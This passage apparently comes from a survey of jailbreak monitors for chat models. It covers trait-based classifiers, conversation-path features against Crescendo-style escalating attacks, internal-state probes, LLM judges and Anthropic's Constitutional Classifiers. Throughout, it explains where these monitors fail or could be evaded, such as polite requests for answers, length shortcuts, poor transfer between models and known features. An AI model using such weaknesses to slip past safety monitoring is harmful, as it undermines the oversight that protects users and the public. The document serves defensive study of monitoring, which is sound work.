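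The group's earlier study, *Jailbreak Detection in Clinical Training LLMs Using Feature-Based Predictive Models* (2025), compared several kinds of classifier that used the human ratings with a language model prompted to spot jailbreaks. The classifiers did better, and a fuzzy decision tree did best. An ordinary decision tree sends a message down one branch at each cut-off, while a fuzzy tree can send a borderline message partly down both. The comparison favors the classifiers, though, because they had human ratings for every message and the prompted model did not. A monitor that needs a panel of raters for each message also can't run on live traffic.

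### Replacing the raters with encoders

Nguyen and colleagues automated the ratings. They converted each rating to a number, with the best behavior scoring highest, and averaged across the six raters. They then fine-tuned seven encoders, small language models that turn text into numerical representations, to predict each trait's average. Some training inputs included the student's earlier messages, mainly for the contextual distraction trait. The researchers kept the best encoder for each trait and passed the four predicted scores to a simple classifier. The classifier never receives the message itself, so the scores are a bottleneck in the sense of Koh and colleagues.

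| Trait | Scale | Best encoder | R² | Typical error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionalism | 1 to 3 | DistilBERT | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Medical relevance | 1 to 3 | BERT | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Ethical behavior | 1 to 5 | BioBERT | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Contextual distraction | 1 to 4 | BioBERT | 0.61 | 0.67 |

R² is the share of the variation in human ratings that the encoder accounts for. It is 0 for an encoder that always predicts the average rating and 1 for a perfect one. These encoders leave between 39% and 50% of the variation unexplained, although part of that is probably disagreement among the raters, which no encoder could predict. Larger encoders didn't do much better, and DistilBERT, with 66 million parameters, beat the 340-million-parameter version of BERT on professionalism.

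The final test used 281 messages from 11 conversations that neither the encoders nor the classifiers had trained on. The published rates for logistic regression imply that it caught 52 of 61 jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 22 of 220 harmless messages (10%). Its flags were correct 70% of the time, but that would fall to 8% if jailbreaks made up 1% of the messages instead of 22%.

The published AUROC of 0.876 probably understates how well the system ranks messages. It equals the average of the recall and the share of harmless messages that the monitor did not flag, which is the result of calculating AUROC from yes-or-no verdicts instead of probabilities. Cross-validation on the training conversations gave 0.967, which may be too high because the encoders had trained on messages from the same conversations.

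Eleven conversations are also a small sample, so a few unusual students could change the results considerably. The conversations came from the same platform and period as the training data, so the test covers new conversations but not distribution shift.

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the test with the human ratings in place of the encoders' scores. The counts below follow from their published rates.

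| Classifier | Human ratings: jailbreaks caught (of 61) | Human ratings: false alarms | Encoder scores: jailbreaks caught (of 61) | Encoder scores: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 53 | 10 | 52 | 22 |
| Fuzzy decision tree | 54 | 9 | 50 | 19 |
| Random forest | 55 | 14 | 50 | 17 |
| Decision tree | 54 | 11 | 44 | 32 |

For logistic regression, the encoders' errors more than doubled the false alarms but caused only one more missed jailbreak. Better encoders might therefore remove about half of the false alarms but leave most of the misses. The ordinary decision tree's performance dropped most. Teams often choose a tree because people can follow its branches, but its sharp cut-offs make it sensitive to small errors in the scores.

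### Tracing one verdict

One false alarm that Nguyen and colleagues discuss is the unfinished message "Jimmy you have any kind", which received low scores although the student apparently meant to ask an ordinary question. The table uses invented scores and weights to show how logistic regression could turn such scores into a flag. The shortfall is the difference between the message's score and the best possible rating.

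| Trait | Score | Shortfall | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionalism | 2.6 of 3 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Medical relevance | 1.6 of 3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Ethical behavior | 4.6 of 5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Contextual distraction | 2.5 of 4 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Fixed starting value | | | | −3.4 |
| Total | | | | 1.0 |

A total of 1.0 corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%, so a monitor with a threshold of 50% flags the message. Medical relevance accounts for nearly half of the positive contributions. An instructor who recognizes the message as the start of a medical question can change that score to 3, which removes 2.1 from the total and lowers the probability to 25%, so the monitor no longer flags the message. The instructor also knows which score caused the flag.

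The decision can be traced back only as far as the four scores. Nobody can tell from BERT's 110 million parameters why it gave this message 1.6 for relevance. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the low scores to the broken sentence, which looks superficially like incoherence. This is plausible, and an instructor could test it by completing the sentence and scoring it again. But a test on one message would not reveal a general rule.

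The weights also need care, because the definitions overlap. A small weight on ethical behavior might mean only that professionalism had taken the credit.

Still, the correction works only because the classifier has no other information. *Calling the Bluff* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) deliberately avoids such a strict design. Its detector for harmful chat predicts a topic, marks words that indicate harm or caution, estimates severity, and then predicts the type of harm. But when it judges type and severity, it gives this chain only 30% of the weight and gives the other 70% to direct predictions from the text. Its verdict on whether the conversation is harmful at all doesn't use the chain's predictions, so correcting a marked word would not change that verdict. The detector scored an average F1 of 0.934 across five types of harm, and the marked words can help a moderator find the relevant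 passage.

### What the four traits miss

Some students asked the simulated patient politely for the diagnosis. Others gave instructions that made no medical sense, such as "Listen to his forehead". Messages like these can earn good ratings on all four traits, so the classifier has no basis for flagging them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest adding features for clinical reasoning and for following the steps of the exercise, and tracking how the probability of a jailbreak changes over a conversation. A readable monitor makes such repairs easier, because a missed message with four good ratings points to a missing feature or a wrong label.

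Some of the labels may be wrong. The annotators marked "You seem a little disoriented. Does this happen often?" as a jailbreak and "YEH LET'S GET BUSY SON" as harmless. In some of the monitor's apparent errors, its classification may be more sensible than the label.

Neither 2-Sigma study trained an end-to-end classifier on the jailbreak labels, though the same encoders could easily have been trained to predict the label directly instead of the four traits. Zheng and colleagues did fine-tune language models on the messages, but to predict the ratings, which the models matched 82% to 84% of the time. Without an end-to-end classifier for comparison, nobody can tell whether basing the verdict on four ratings reduced accuracy, or perhaps improved it by preventing a model from overfitting to quirks of the roughly 2,000 training messages. The studies show that a readable final step can work, but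 they leave open Rudin's question of whether it works as well as an end-to-end classifier.

Neither study tested deliberate evasion. The students had no reason to disguise their messages from a monitor, and the monitor still missed some of their polite requests for the answer. The reported recall therefore applies to students who aren't trying to avoid detection. Students who knew the four traits could presumably evade the monitor more often. Later evidence, including Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, bears on how much publishing the features helps an attacker.

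The platform's developers have proposed using the same four traits for teaching. *A Fuzzy Supervisor Agent Design for Clinical Reasoning Assistance* (Zheng, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that applies fuzzy rules about the traits while a student works and offers feedback when the student runs into difficulty. Named traits suit teaching better than a probability of misuse because a student can act on being told that a question was irrelevant. The paper presents a design and does not report a trial with students.

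### Plain assertions in place of graded traits

Rating "professionalism" requires an overall impression. *EduBehaviors* (Bernado, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) breaks such judgments into smaller ones. Its task is to label what teachers do in mathematics lessons with six "talk moves", such as pressing a student for reasoning, or with "none". Language models judge whether assertions like "the utterance contains a question" are true of each thing a teacher says, and a logistic regression combines the answers.

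The researchers used 103 such assertions and 100 simple checks for common words. Language models drafted the assertions, 72 from lesson transcripts and 31 from the manual that defines the talk moves. Five language models then annotated 50 lessons containing 14,341 teacher utterances. The training method pushes the weights of less useful features toward zero, and a researcher can inspect the features that remain. The presence of the word "why" best separated pressing for reasoning from pressing for accuracy, which matches the manual's definition.

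With Claude Opus 5 as the annotator, the logistic regression classifier had a macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the seven labels) of 0.764 and a kappa of 0.756 against expert labels. The best result from prompting a model directly was a macro-F1 of 0.61 and a kappa of 0.58. Part of that gap may be because the prompted model, Claude Opus 4.5, was older and saw only a few labelled examples, while the classifier learned from thousands.

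A more useful comparison is with a RoBERTa model that other researchers had fine-tuned on expert labels from the same collection, which reached 0.76. The 2-Sigma studies lack this type of comparison. The readable rule did about as well as the RoBERTa model, though the tests were not identical, and it came close with only two of the five annotators. The weakest annotator, GPT-OSS 120B, led to a macro-F1 of 0.649 with the same assertions and training method.

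The choice of annotator affects performance even when the classifier is fixed. Bernado and colleagues fitted a classifier to one annotator's answers and applied it unchanged to another's. Performance varied widely between pairs of annotators but stayed high for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the two that agreed most often about the assertions.

They also trained small encoders to imitate those two models' answers and tested them on 495 other lessons. When given the encoders' answers, a classifier fitted to Claude's answers had a macro-F1 of 0.578, compared with 0.584 for one fitted to the encoders' own. This was an easy case, since the encoders had learned partly from Claude. The wider result means that if a company's monitor uses an LLM to fill in a codebook, replacing the LLM can change the monitor's verdicts even if every definition and weight stays the same. The company would need to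 test the new LLM with the existing rule and perhaps refit the rule.

Although each assertion was written as a true-or-false statement, some were still ambiguous, and agreement among the five annotators varied greatly. Bernado and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can handle more than two annotators. Alpha was 0.94 for whether the utterance contains a student's name, 0.31 for whether it contains encouragement and 0.22 for whether it refers to student behavior. The median across all assertions was 0.52.

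Separating the answers from the rule also helps to diagnose errors. Of the 1,654 errors with Claude Opus 5 as annotator, 20% would disappear if the classifier used the majority's answers, and another 25% if it used some other annotator's. The remaining 55% would remain either way, so fixing them requires new assertions or a different rule. The two 2-Sigma tests allow a rougher version of this diagnosis, in which the encoders account for many of the false alarms and the traits or labels account for most of the misses.

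Better answers cost more. The full set of assertions for 50 lessons cost $193 with Claude Opus 5 and $8 with GPT-5.6 Luna, whose classifier reached 0.728. The encoders run on a laptop, but they process each utterance without the conversation before it. Their F1 for recognizing when a teacher restates a student's words was 0.37, compared with 0.84 for Claude Opus 5, which was given the whole lesson.

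### Whether a feature measures what its name says

Bernado and colleagues warn that agreement between models does not establish construct validity, because the models may share the same mistakes. Accurate verdicts don't establish it either. Suppose someone replaced the four 2-Sigma scores with four weighted combinations of them, from which the original scores could be recovered. A logistic regression trained on these combinations could give virtually the same verdicts, even though none of them would measure professionalism. The original classifier's accuracy therefore can't show that its "professionalism" score measures professionalism.

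In *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC*, Yeh, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested whether LIWC counts improve a modern classifier and, if so, whether the improvement comes from the named categories. LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) is a dictionary that psychologists have long used to study language. It assigns words to categories such as negative emotion, self-reference and bodily concerns, and reports the share of a person's words in each, using counts that anyone can check.

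The researchers used five datasets in English and Chinese, with between 52 and 275 participants each. The recordings ranged from interviews with a virtual interviewer to psychiatric consultations, and the labels came from questionnaires, clinical rating scales or diagnoses. The classifiers started from numerical representations of each person's recorded speech, and in one setup also of the transcript. Yeh and colleagues then added either the real LIWC scores or one of three substitutes:

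- a rotated version, which blends the categories into new numbers that retain nearly all the information but no longer correspond to any named category;
- a shuffled version, which gives each participant someone else's complete LIWC profile;
- a random version, which draws each category's value separately from the values in the training data.

If the real scores beat the shuffled ones, the classifier is using information about the individual participant. Beating the rotated scores would show only that the classifier works better with the original arrangement of the numbers, which may or may not be because of what the categories mean. The table gives the average difference in macro-F1 between real LIWC and each alternative, with positive values favoring real LIWC.

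| Real LIWC compared with | Added to speech and text representations | Added to WhiSPA, a speech model with psychological training |
|---|---|---|
| No LIWC | +0.002 | −0.008 |
| Rotated LIWC | +0.009 | +0.024 |
| Another participant's LIWC | +0.008 | −0.001 |
| Random values | +0.006 | −0.003 |

None of the eight differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, partly because the test could not produce a p-value below 0.0625 with only five datasets. Yeh and colleagues therefore don't conclude that LIWC contains no information about depression. When they ran the same procedure on a learned representation of the transcripts, the real values outperformed the shuffled ones by 0.082 and the random ones by 0.057. This shows that the method can detect larger effects, so any contribution from LIWC in these setups was probably small.

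The experiment tested LIWC as an addition to opaque representations that may already contain much of the same information, so it doesn't show how well a monitor based on LIWC alone would perform. But it weakens a common argument for mixed systems, that when adding readable features improves an opaque classifier, the improvement comes from the psychological concepts the features are named after. A team could run the shuffled and random comparisons on its own monitor before making that claim.

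The results for each category also varied between datasets. In both sets of English interviews, participants labelled as depressed tended to use more words about negative emotion, the body and death. The other three datasets were less consistent, and greater self-focus, which earlier research had linked to depression, did not appear reliably. The dictionary included about 96% of the words in the English interviews but only 72% to 83% in the Chinese recordings. In one Chinese dataset, half of the participants spoke about 68 words or fewer, and on average 43% of a participant's categories were empty. A low score for negative emotion there might mean that the person expressed little distress, or only that the recording was too short to detect it with the dictionary. Even in a long transcript, counting words doesn't distinguish "I was sad" from "I was never sad".

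## Detecting multi-turn jailbreaks from the path a conversation takes

The features in the earlier cases describe what people say, such as a greeting, a complaint or an irrelevant question. But a jailbreak spread over several messages may contain little that stands out in any one of them. Some researchers therefore measure how a conversation moves from one message to the next, whatever its subject. *PSYCHOPASS* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) represents each message as a point in space and the conversation as a path through those points. The researchers asked whether a conversation in which an attacker steers a chat model toward forbidden material follows a recognizable path before the model produces any of that material.

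### Path length, displacement and directness

Ozmen and Majumdar compared two encoders, which turn each message into as many as 4,096 coordinates. In one, each coordinate stands for a word, and its value is high when the message uses that word and few other messages do. The other is a language model. Its coordinates have no names, but it gives messages with similar meanings similar coordinates.

The path length L is the sum of the distances between consecutive messages. The displacement D is the straight-line distance from the first message to the last. Directness is D/L, which equals 1 for a straight path and approaches 0 when a long conversation ends near where it began.

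Suppose four messages lie at (0,0), (1,0), (1,1) and (2,1) in two dimensions. Each step has length 1, so the path length L is 3. The displacement D from the first message to the last is √(2² + 1²), or about 2.24, so directness is D/L, or about 0.75. Four messages at (0,0), (1,0), (2,0) and (3,0) also have a path length of 3, but their displacement is 3, so their directness is 1.

Ozmen and Majumdar also measured the average step, the variation in step size and the tendency to return to earlier regions. Other features describe timing, such as the longest run of messages over which a coordinate never rises. A logistic regression or a collection of small decision trees then combines all these numbers.

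A reviewer can recompute any of these features, but it is harder to say what they mean. Unlike a count of thank-yous, which a reviewer can trace to particular words in the transcript, a path length of 3 can't be traced to any particular sentence.

### A near-perfect score that came from length

All 7,525 conversations in the study were simulated attacks. One language model played the attacker, using Crescendo, an automated method of gradually escalating requests. Each attack targeted one of four models, and another model judged whether the target had complied. An attack ended when it succeeded or after eight exchanges (a user message and a reply). Overall, 69.6% of attacks succeeded, with success rates ranging from 48% against gpt-oss-120b to 81% against Qwen 2.5 7B.

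The classifiers distinguished successful attacks from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.991 with both encoders. The score was this high because an attack's length was almost enough to predict whether it succeeded. Failed attacks always ran for eight exchanges, while successful ones took 3.3 on average.

Several path features depend on the number of messages, and even a ratio like directness can do so. Suppose every message is exactly 1 away from every other, which is possible in a space with thousands of dimensions. An attack that succeeds in three exchanges has six messages, so its path length is 5. A failed attack has 16 messages and a path length of 15. Displacement is 1 in both cases, so directness (displacement divided by path length) is 0.20 for the successful attack and 0.07 for the failed one.

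Ozmen and Majumdar found the problem by scrambling each feature in turn and checking how much the predictions worsened. The number of exchanges mattered most. When they removed it, path length became the most important feature and the AUROC stayed at 0.991. The researchers could see why because the features had names and formulas, whereas the same score from an opaque model could easily have been mistaken for a breakthrough.

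Readable features alone did not expose the error, though, because the researchers had to run the check and know the rule that ended each attack. Cutting every conversation to the same length would have revealed the same problem in an opaque model. Ozmen and Majumdar recommend that future studies report results with and without this step.

A live monitor could not use conversation length as a shortcut, because after two exchanges nobody knows whether the conversation will last three or eight. On finished conversations, a rule that treats short ones as successful attacks would flag many ordinary chats.

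### What remained at equal length

To remove the shortcut, Ozmen and Majumdar used only the first six exchanges of conversations that had at least six. This left 2,926 conversations, of which 21.9% were successful attacks. AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. Recall was 0.66 to 0.69, but precision was only 0.29 to 0.32, compared with 0.22 for flagging at random. These figures imply that the classifiers flagged 40% to 46% of the failed attacks.

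The published percentages also imply that this set contains nearly all the failed attacks but only about 640 of the roughly 5,240 successful ones. Most successful attacks had finished before the sixth exchange, so the test can't show how well path features would detect them.

Ozmen and Majumdar then hid the later exchanges to see how early the signal appeared. The table compares a logistic regression on path features with Llama Guard 4, Meta's classifier for harmful content.

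| Exchanges visible | AUROC, path features | AUROC, Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

Even two exchanges carried some information about the outcome. The comparison with Llama Guard favors the path features, because the logistic regression was trained on the outcomes of similar attacks and Llama Guard was not trained for this task. The openings of successful and failed attacks may contain equally little harmful content. Attacks also succeeded at very different rates against the four targets, so a classifier could have gained some accuracy from features that reflected the target's writing style.

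More importantly, the study compares successful attacks with failed ones and contains no ordinary conversations, so it can't show whether path features distinguish an attacker from a student asking a series of follow-up questions. It also gives no false positive rate for ordinary users. A safety team would usually want to detect failed attacks too, but this classifier treats them as negatives.

Ozmen and Majumdar estimate that length supplied about 95% of the original signal. They assume that scores for successful and failed attacks follow bell curves with the same spread and centers d standard deviations apart. AUROC is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.991 corresponds to d = 3.35, and 0.70 corresponds to d = 0.74. If length and shape contribute independently, their squared distances add up, so shape accounts for 0.74²/3.35², or 4.9%, and length for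 the rest. Both AUROCs are inputs to this calculation, so it restates the drop between them and doesn't test the assumptions.

The meaning of the remaining signal is also unclear. No type of feature mattered reliably with both encoders and both classifiers. With the word-based encoder, long runs of falling coordinates were among the most useful features. A falling coordinate in that encoder means only that some word is becoming less prominent, but Ozmen and Majumdar interpret the runs as the target gradually giving in. This is a guess about what the runs measure, and they did not test it.

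The signal may also be specific to Crescendo, the only attack method in the study. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) compared Crescendo with two other automated methods on three open-weight chat models. For each method, they calculated the direction in a model's internal states that separates harmful conversations from harmless ones. The directions differed considerably, and each usually worked best on attacks from the method used to find it. A team that wants to use path features should therefore test them on attack methods absent from the training data.

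### A learned model of the whole conversation

In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, researchers at the security company Zscaler trained a neural network that learned which patterns matter from 98,626 labelled conversations. One part of the network summarizes each message separately. A second part compares up to 24 of these summaries, using their order and who sent each message, and can also refer back to individual words.

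On a benchmark of 14,038 other conversations, the network had an F1 of 93.94%, with a precision of 95.9%, a recall of 92.1% and a false positive rate of 2.8%. Claude Opus 4.7, prompted to do the same task, had an F1 of 86.9% and a false positive rate of 5.8%. The network had an advantage because it was trained on many of the kinds of conversation in the benchmark. Its precision was also high partly because 42% of the benchmark conversations were jailbreaks. If one conversation in 1,000 were a jailbreak, about 3% of the network's flags would be correct.

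Nobody can trace one of these flags to a rule, but testing a simpler version gives some idea of what information the network depends on. When the researchers replaced the second part with an average of the message summaries, AUROC fell only from 0.987 to 0.960. An average contains no information about order, so most of the network's ability to rank conversations doesn't depend on the order of their messages. Recall fell much further, from 92.1% to 75.6%, so the second part made a practical difference.

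The researchers added 278 harmless conversations of more than 20 messages to the benchmark so that long conversations would not all be attacks. But they don't report results at equal length, so it's unclear how much of the score comes from length. They also found that the network gave more weight to late messages in jailbreaks than in harmless conversations, up to 16 times as much at the 21st message. They see this as a learned sensitivity to escalation. But a ten-message conversation has no 21st message, so the jailbreaks' greater length could produce much the same pattern. Length doesn't readily explain why the highest ratios were for user messages, so the network had probably learned something besides length.

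A classifier could also gain accuracy by recognizing synthetic text. The researchers report generating 55% of the jailbreaks but only about 15% of the harmless conversations, most of which came from public collections, including real conversations with ChatGPT. They removed test conversations that shared openings or endings with the training data, but the remaining ones could still share its style. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found shortcuts of this kind in a classifier for malicious prompts, where 28% of the most important features were tied to particular datasets.

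In *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions*, Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026) dealt with length more directly by matching conversation lengths across 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless examples. They also produced difficult harmless examples by rewriting the risky parts of attacks as discussions of safety. Their opaque network estimates how many exchanges remain before the chat model produces something harmful. It predicted 88.3% of these failures, 2.41 exchanges ahead on average, with a false alarm rate of 12.3%.

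That false alarm rate is more than four times Zscaler's, but the two aren't comparable. Forecasting is harder than classifying a nearly complete conversation, and the rewritten attacks are more like real attacks than most ordinary chats are. Because of that similarity, 12.3% may not be the rate a company would see on its own traffic.

### Path measures on a chat model's internal states

A monitor can also calculate the path from the chat model's own internal states, as Kulkarni (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Detection*, does. After each user message, Kulkarni records the model's state at one layer, which for Gemma 3 27B is a list of 5,376 numbers. Five measures then describe how this state has moved:

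- the size of the latest step;
- the similarity in direction between the latest two states;
- the path length so far;
- the change in step size;
- the average step.

A collection of decision trees takes the five measures and the raw state as inputs. This monitor is partly readable, because the measures have simple formulas but the 5,376 inputs from the raw state have no names.

On 797 synthetic conversations, adding the five measures raised the share of attacks detected from 76.2% to 93.8%, with a false positive rate of 3.5%. The measures alone detected 89.6%. In a later comparison across four chat models, however, monitors that used only the five measures flagged 57% to 74% of harmless conversations. Monitors needed the raw states to tell attacks from other conversations that moved around a lot, so the readable measures could not work as a monitor by themselves.

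Conversation length may have influenced detection here too. Kulkarni included the position of each message, then removed it because it could reveal length, and detection improved slightly. But Kulkarni kept the path length so far, which *PSYCHOPASS* shows can easily stand in for a count of exchanges. Kulkarni also limited conversations to 4,096 tokens (word fragments), but their lengths could still differ below that limit.

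After training only on synthetic conversations, the monitor flagged 99.1% of the harmless conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real people's chats with many different models. Kulkarni then trained it on a mixture of synthetic conversations, LMSYS conversations and SafeDialBench, a collection of attacks. The best version detected 89.4% of the attacks in a similar mixture, with a false positive rate of 2.4%.

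Detection rates varied widely around this average. The monitors detected only 47% to 71% of the LMSYS attacks, conversations in which OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged a message. They detected at least 99.5% of SafeDialBench attacks when the training data included that collection, and none when it didn't. Kulkarni concludes that each collection contains different kinds of attack. But every SafeDialBench conversation is an attack, so a monitor that merely recognized the collection would show the same pattern.

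These monitors also transfer poorly between chat models. When Kulkarni applied the five measures to a model other than the one used in training, the average F1 was about 50%. A company would need new labelled conversations whenever it changed its model. It would also need access to the model's internal states, as Google has for its activation probes for Gemini.

Kulkarni tested evasion by mathematically altering the recorded states. With a moderate alteration, detection stayed at 88% to 89%. Nobody tried to write messages that would fool the monitor, so this is much weaker evidence than Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, which used paid attackers.

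### Harmless chats that flatter a detector

The choice of harmless conversations in a test can affect the result as much as the choice of detector. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) shows this with GradSafe, an existing detector for single prompts. GradSafe calculates how the chat model's parameters would have to change to make the model more likely to agree to a request. This pattern of changes is called a gradient. The detector's score is the similarity between the gradient for a new request and the average gradient for known harmful requests. The calculation is well defined, but nobody can say what the individual parameters contribute, so the detector is opaque.

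The researchers applied GradSafe to user messages, either one at a time or in groups of consecutive messages, and kept the highest score in each conversation. The attacks were 537 jailbreaks written by people and 149 successful ones generated automatically with Crescendo. The harmless conversations were either 183 synthetic chats about topics like cooking and travel, or 2,000 real conversations from the WildChat collection. The table gives the AUROC for each combination they report.

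| Chat model | Attacks | Harmless chats | One message at a time | Three messages | Whole history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Written by people | Synthetic | – | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Written by people | Real | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Successful Crescendo | Real | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Written by people | Real | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

Scores near chance therefore came from the successful Crescendo attacks and from Qwen. On Llama, the detector ranked human-written attacks above real harmless chats fairly often, but even the best setting caught only 51% of them at a false positive rate of 10%. The score of 0.31 for Crescendo is worse than chance, so successful attacks usually looked safer to the detector than ordinary chats. The harmful material typically appeared in the model's replies, which this detector doesn't examine.

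A threshold chosen on the synthetic chats would be unusable in practice because, with groups of three messages, it flagged 90.9% of the real chats, compared with 8.7% of the synthetic ones. Sheta and colleagues attribute the difference partly to content, since real users role-play, argue and ask about sensitive subjects.

Conversation length also contributed. Most of the synthetic chats had only two user messages, while the researchers matched the real ones to the attacks in length. A detector that keeps the highest score is more likely to flag longer conversations, because they have more chances to score high, so the 0.98 may partly reflect the same shortcut as the 0.991 in *PSYCHOPASS*. Some of the real chats also contain jailbreak text. The researchers kept these chats as part of normal traffic, so a few of the apparent false alarms may have been correct.

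*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports a smaller effect of the same kind. The researchers set each detector's threshold to catch 90% of the attacks in their own benchmark, then tested the detectors on about 1,000 real conversations. One detector flagged 11.6% of the conversations when its threshold was set on the original benchmark and 20.0% when it was set on a paraphrased version. Two other detectors flagged none in either case. The researchers had already removed conversations containing known unsafe keywords, so all of these rates may be higher on unfiltered traffic.

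The GradSafe results also differ between models on how much context a monitor should use. On Llama, scoring one message at a time worked best, and Sheta and colleagues suggest that harmless messages dilute the signal. On Qwen, scoring the whole history worked best. Husieva and Alvarez, who studied internal states instead of gradients, found that harmful conversations were easiest to separate when the model had the full conversation. The best amount of context therefore depends on the model and the detector.

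### Giving a judge a written taxonomy

An LLM judge can use a plain-language list of attack techniques, which a safety team can read and revise. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a list helps. They asked 48 students to attack Minerva 7B, a chat model trained mainly on Italian and English, and collected 1,364 conversations, most in Italian. They also wrote a taxonomy with seven families of technique, such as impersonation and persuasion, each divided into more specific types.

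The researchers then gave GPT-5 the user's messages from 91 successful attacks and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. GPT-5 detected 65.9% of the attacks without the taxonomy and 78.0% with it. With the taxonomy, it detected 13 attacks that it had missed without it, but missed two that it had detected. Chance alone would rarely produce this difference.

But all 91 conversations were attacks, so a judge that answered yes every time would have scored 100%. Giving GPT-5 a long list of techniques might simply make it more likely to flag any conversation. The study can't rule this out because it included no harmless conversations from which to measure a false positive rate. Giarrusso and colleagues had also refined the taxonomy using the conversations from the same exercise, so it may help less with attacks from elsewhere.

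The judge was much worse at naming the techniques. In a separate test, it received the conversation up to the model's last reply and had to list the techniques the user had applied. Average recall for the seven families was 0.22 without the taxonomy and 0.26 with it. For the more specific types, recall rose from 0.14 to 0.20 with the taxonomy. GPT-5 could therefore often recognize an attack without identifying the method. A reviewer might still find its flags useful, but should not treat the named technique as the reason for a flag. A company that counted those names would get an inaccurate picture of how people attack its system.

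## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Most tests of path-based detectors use recorded attacks, so attackers can't adapt after seeing which messages the detector flags. Anthropic has paid people to spend thousands of hours attacking its Constitutional Classifiers and adapting in this way. These monitors block requests and replies that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them from a specification in plain language, but nobody can inspect how they apply it.

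### Training from a written specification

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start with a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. Their example constitution for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, but forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals or scaling up their production. Without the allowed entries, the classifiers refuse too many harmless requests.

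A language model without safety training then writes requests covering every entry, and replies to those requests. A second model removes any refusals. The researchers create more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and rewriting them in known jailbreak styles, and another model generates new attacks. The researchers add harmless text from contractors and fine-tune language models on the whole labelled collection.

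The first version had one classifier that scored the user's input and another that scored the reply as the chat model produced it. After each token, the second classifier estimated the probability that the full reply would be harmful, and the system cut the reply off as soon as an estimate passed the threshold. This is the maximum rule used in forecasting hostile discussions. A company running a live filter has little alternative, because it cannot take back text that the user has already read.

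A constitution resembles a codebook, but it affects a classifier only through training. An LLM judge receives its codebook every time it labels a conversation, whereas a constitutional classifier receives only the conversation, having been trained on examples that another model wrote from the constitution. Editing a line of the constitution therefore changes nothing until Anthropic generates new examples and retrains the classifier. The classifier may also learn something that the constitution doesn't mention. If the invented harmful requests happened to be longer than the harmless ones, it could learn to flag long requests. Sharma, Tong and colleagues write that the constitution makes the classifiers' intended behavior interpretable, but it does not show what the classifiers actually learned.

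### The 2025 results

In an automated test using jailbreaks kept out of training, Claude refused 14% of attempts without the classifiers and over 95% with them. The classifiers increased refusals on ordinary Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

The human test used an earlier prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all questions in a field. Over an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But Sharma, Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the prototype refused far more requests than later versions. The 3,000 hours and the 0.38 points come from different systems, so they are not evidence that one classifier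 was both that robust and that unobtrusive.

One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but it resulted from a deployment error that let participants receive some text after the classifier had correctly flagged it.

### Scoring the reply together with the request

A harmful reply may be recognizable only alongside the request that prompted it, but the 2025 output classifier never received the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) replaced the input and output classifiers with one "exchange classifier". It scores the user's input, then scores the reply in batches of tokens, with the conversation so far as context. This required no new training method because the existing input classifier already worked well in this role.

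The change increased the safeguard's compute use by about 50%, since a larger model now had to score every reply. To reduce this, the researchers built a cascade like that of Akpinar and colleagues, in which a small classifier passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one. Many false alarms are tolerable at the first stage because a flag there leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the smaller one uses about 0.33. Sending 10% of traffic to the second stage adds 0.10, for a total of 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. Newer models and better engineering reduced compute further, and the whole system used 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier alone.

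A cascade also has a weakness, because its second stage can't catch attacks that the first stage lets through. If the first stage escalates 95% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches about 90%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to escalate the vast majority of attacks in their internal collection. A new kind of attack could still score below that threshold.

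### Adding a probe

Since the first stage accounted for most of the computation, the final design replaces it with a linear activation probe. The probe uses internal states that the chat model already computes, so it adds very little work. The researchers estimate that a probe on the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with four billion parameters.

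Such a probe is hard to train to work while a reply is still in progress, because each label describes a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe toward a 50% probability of harm throughout that paragraph.

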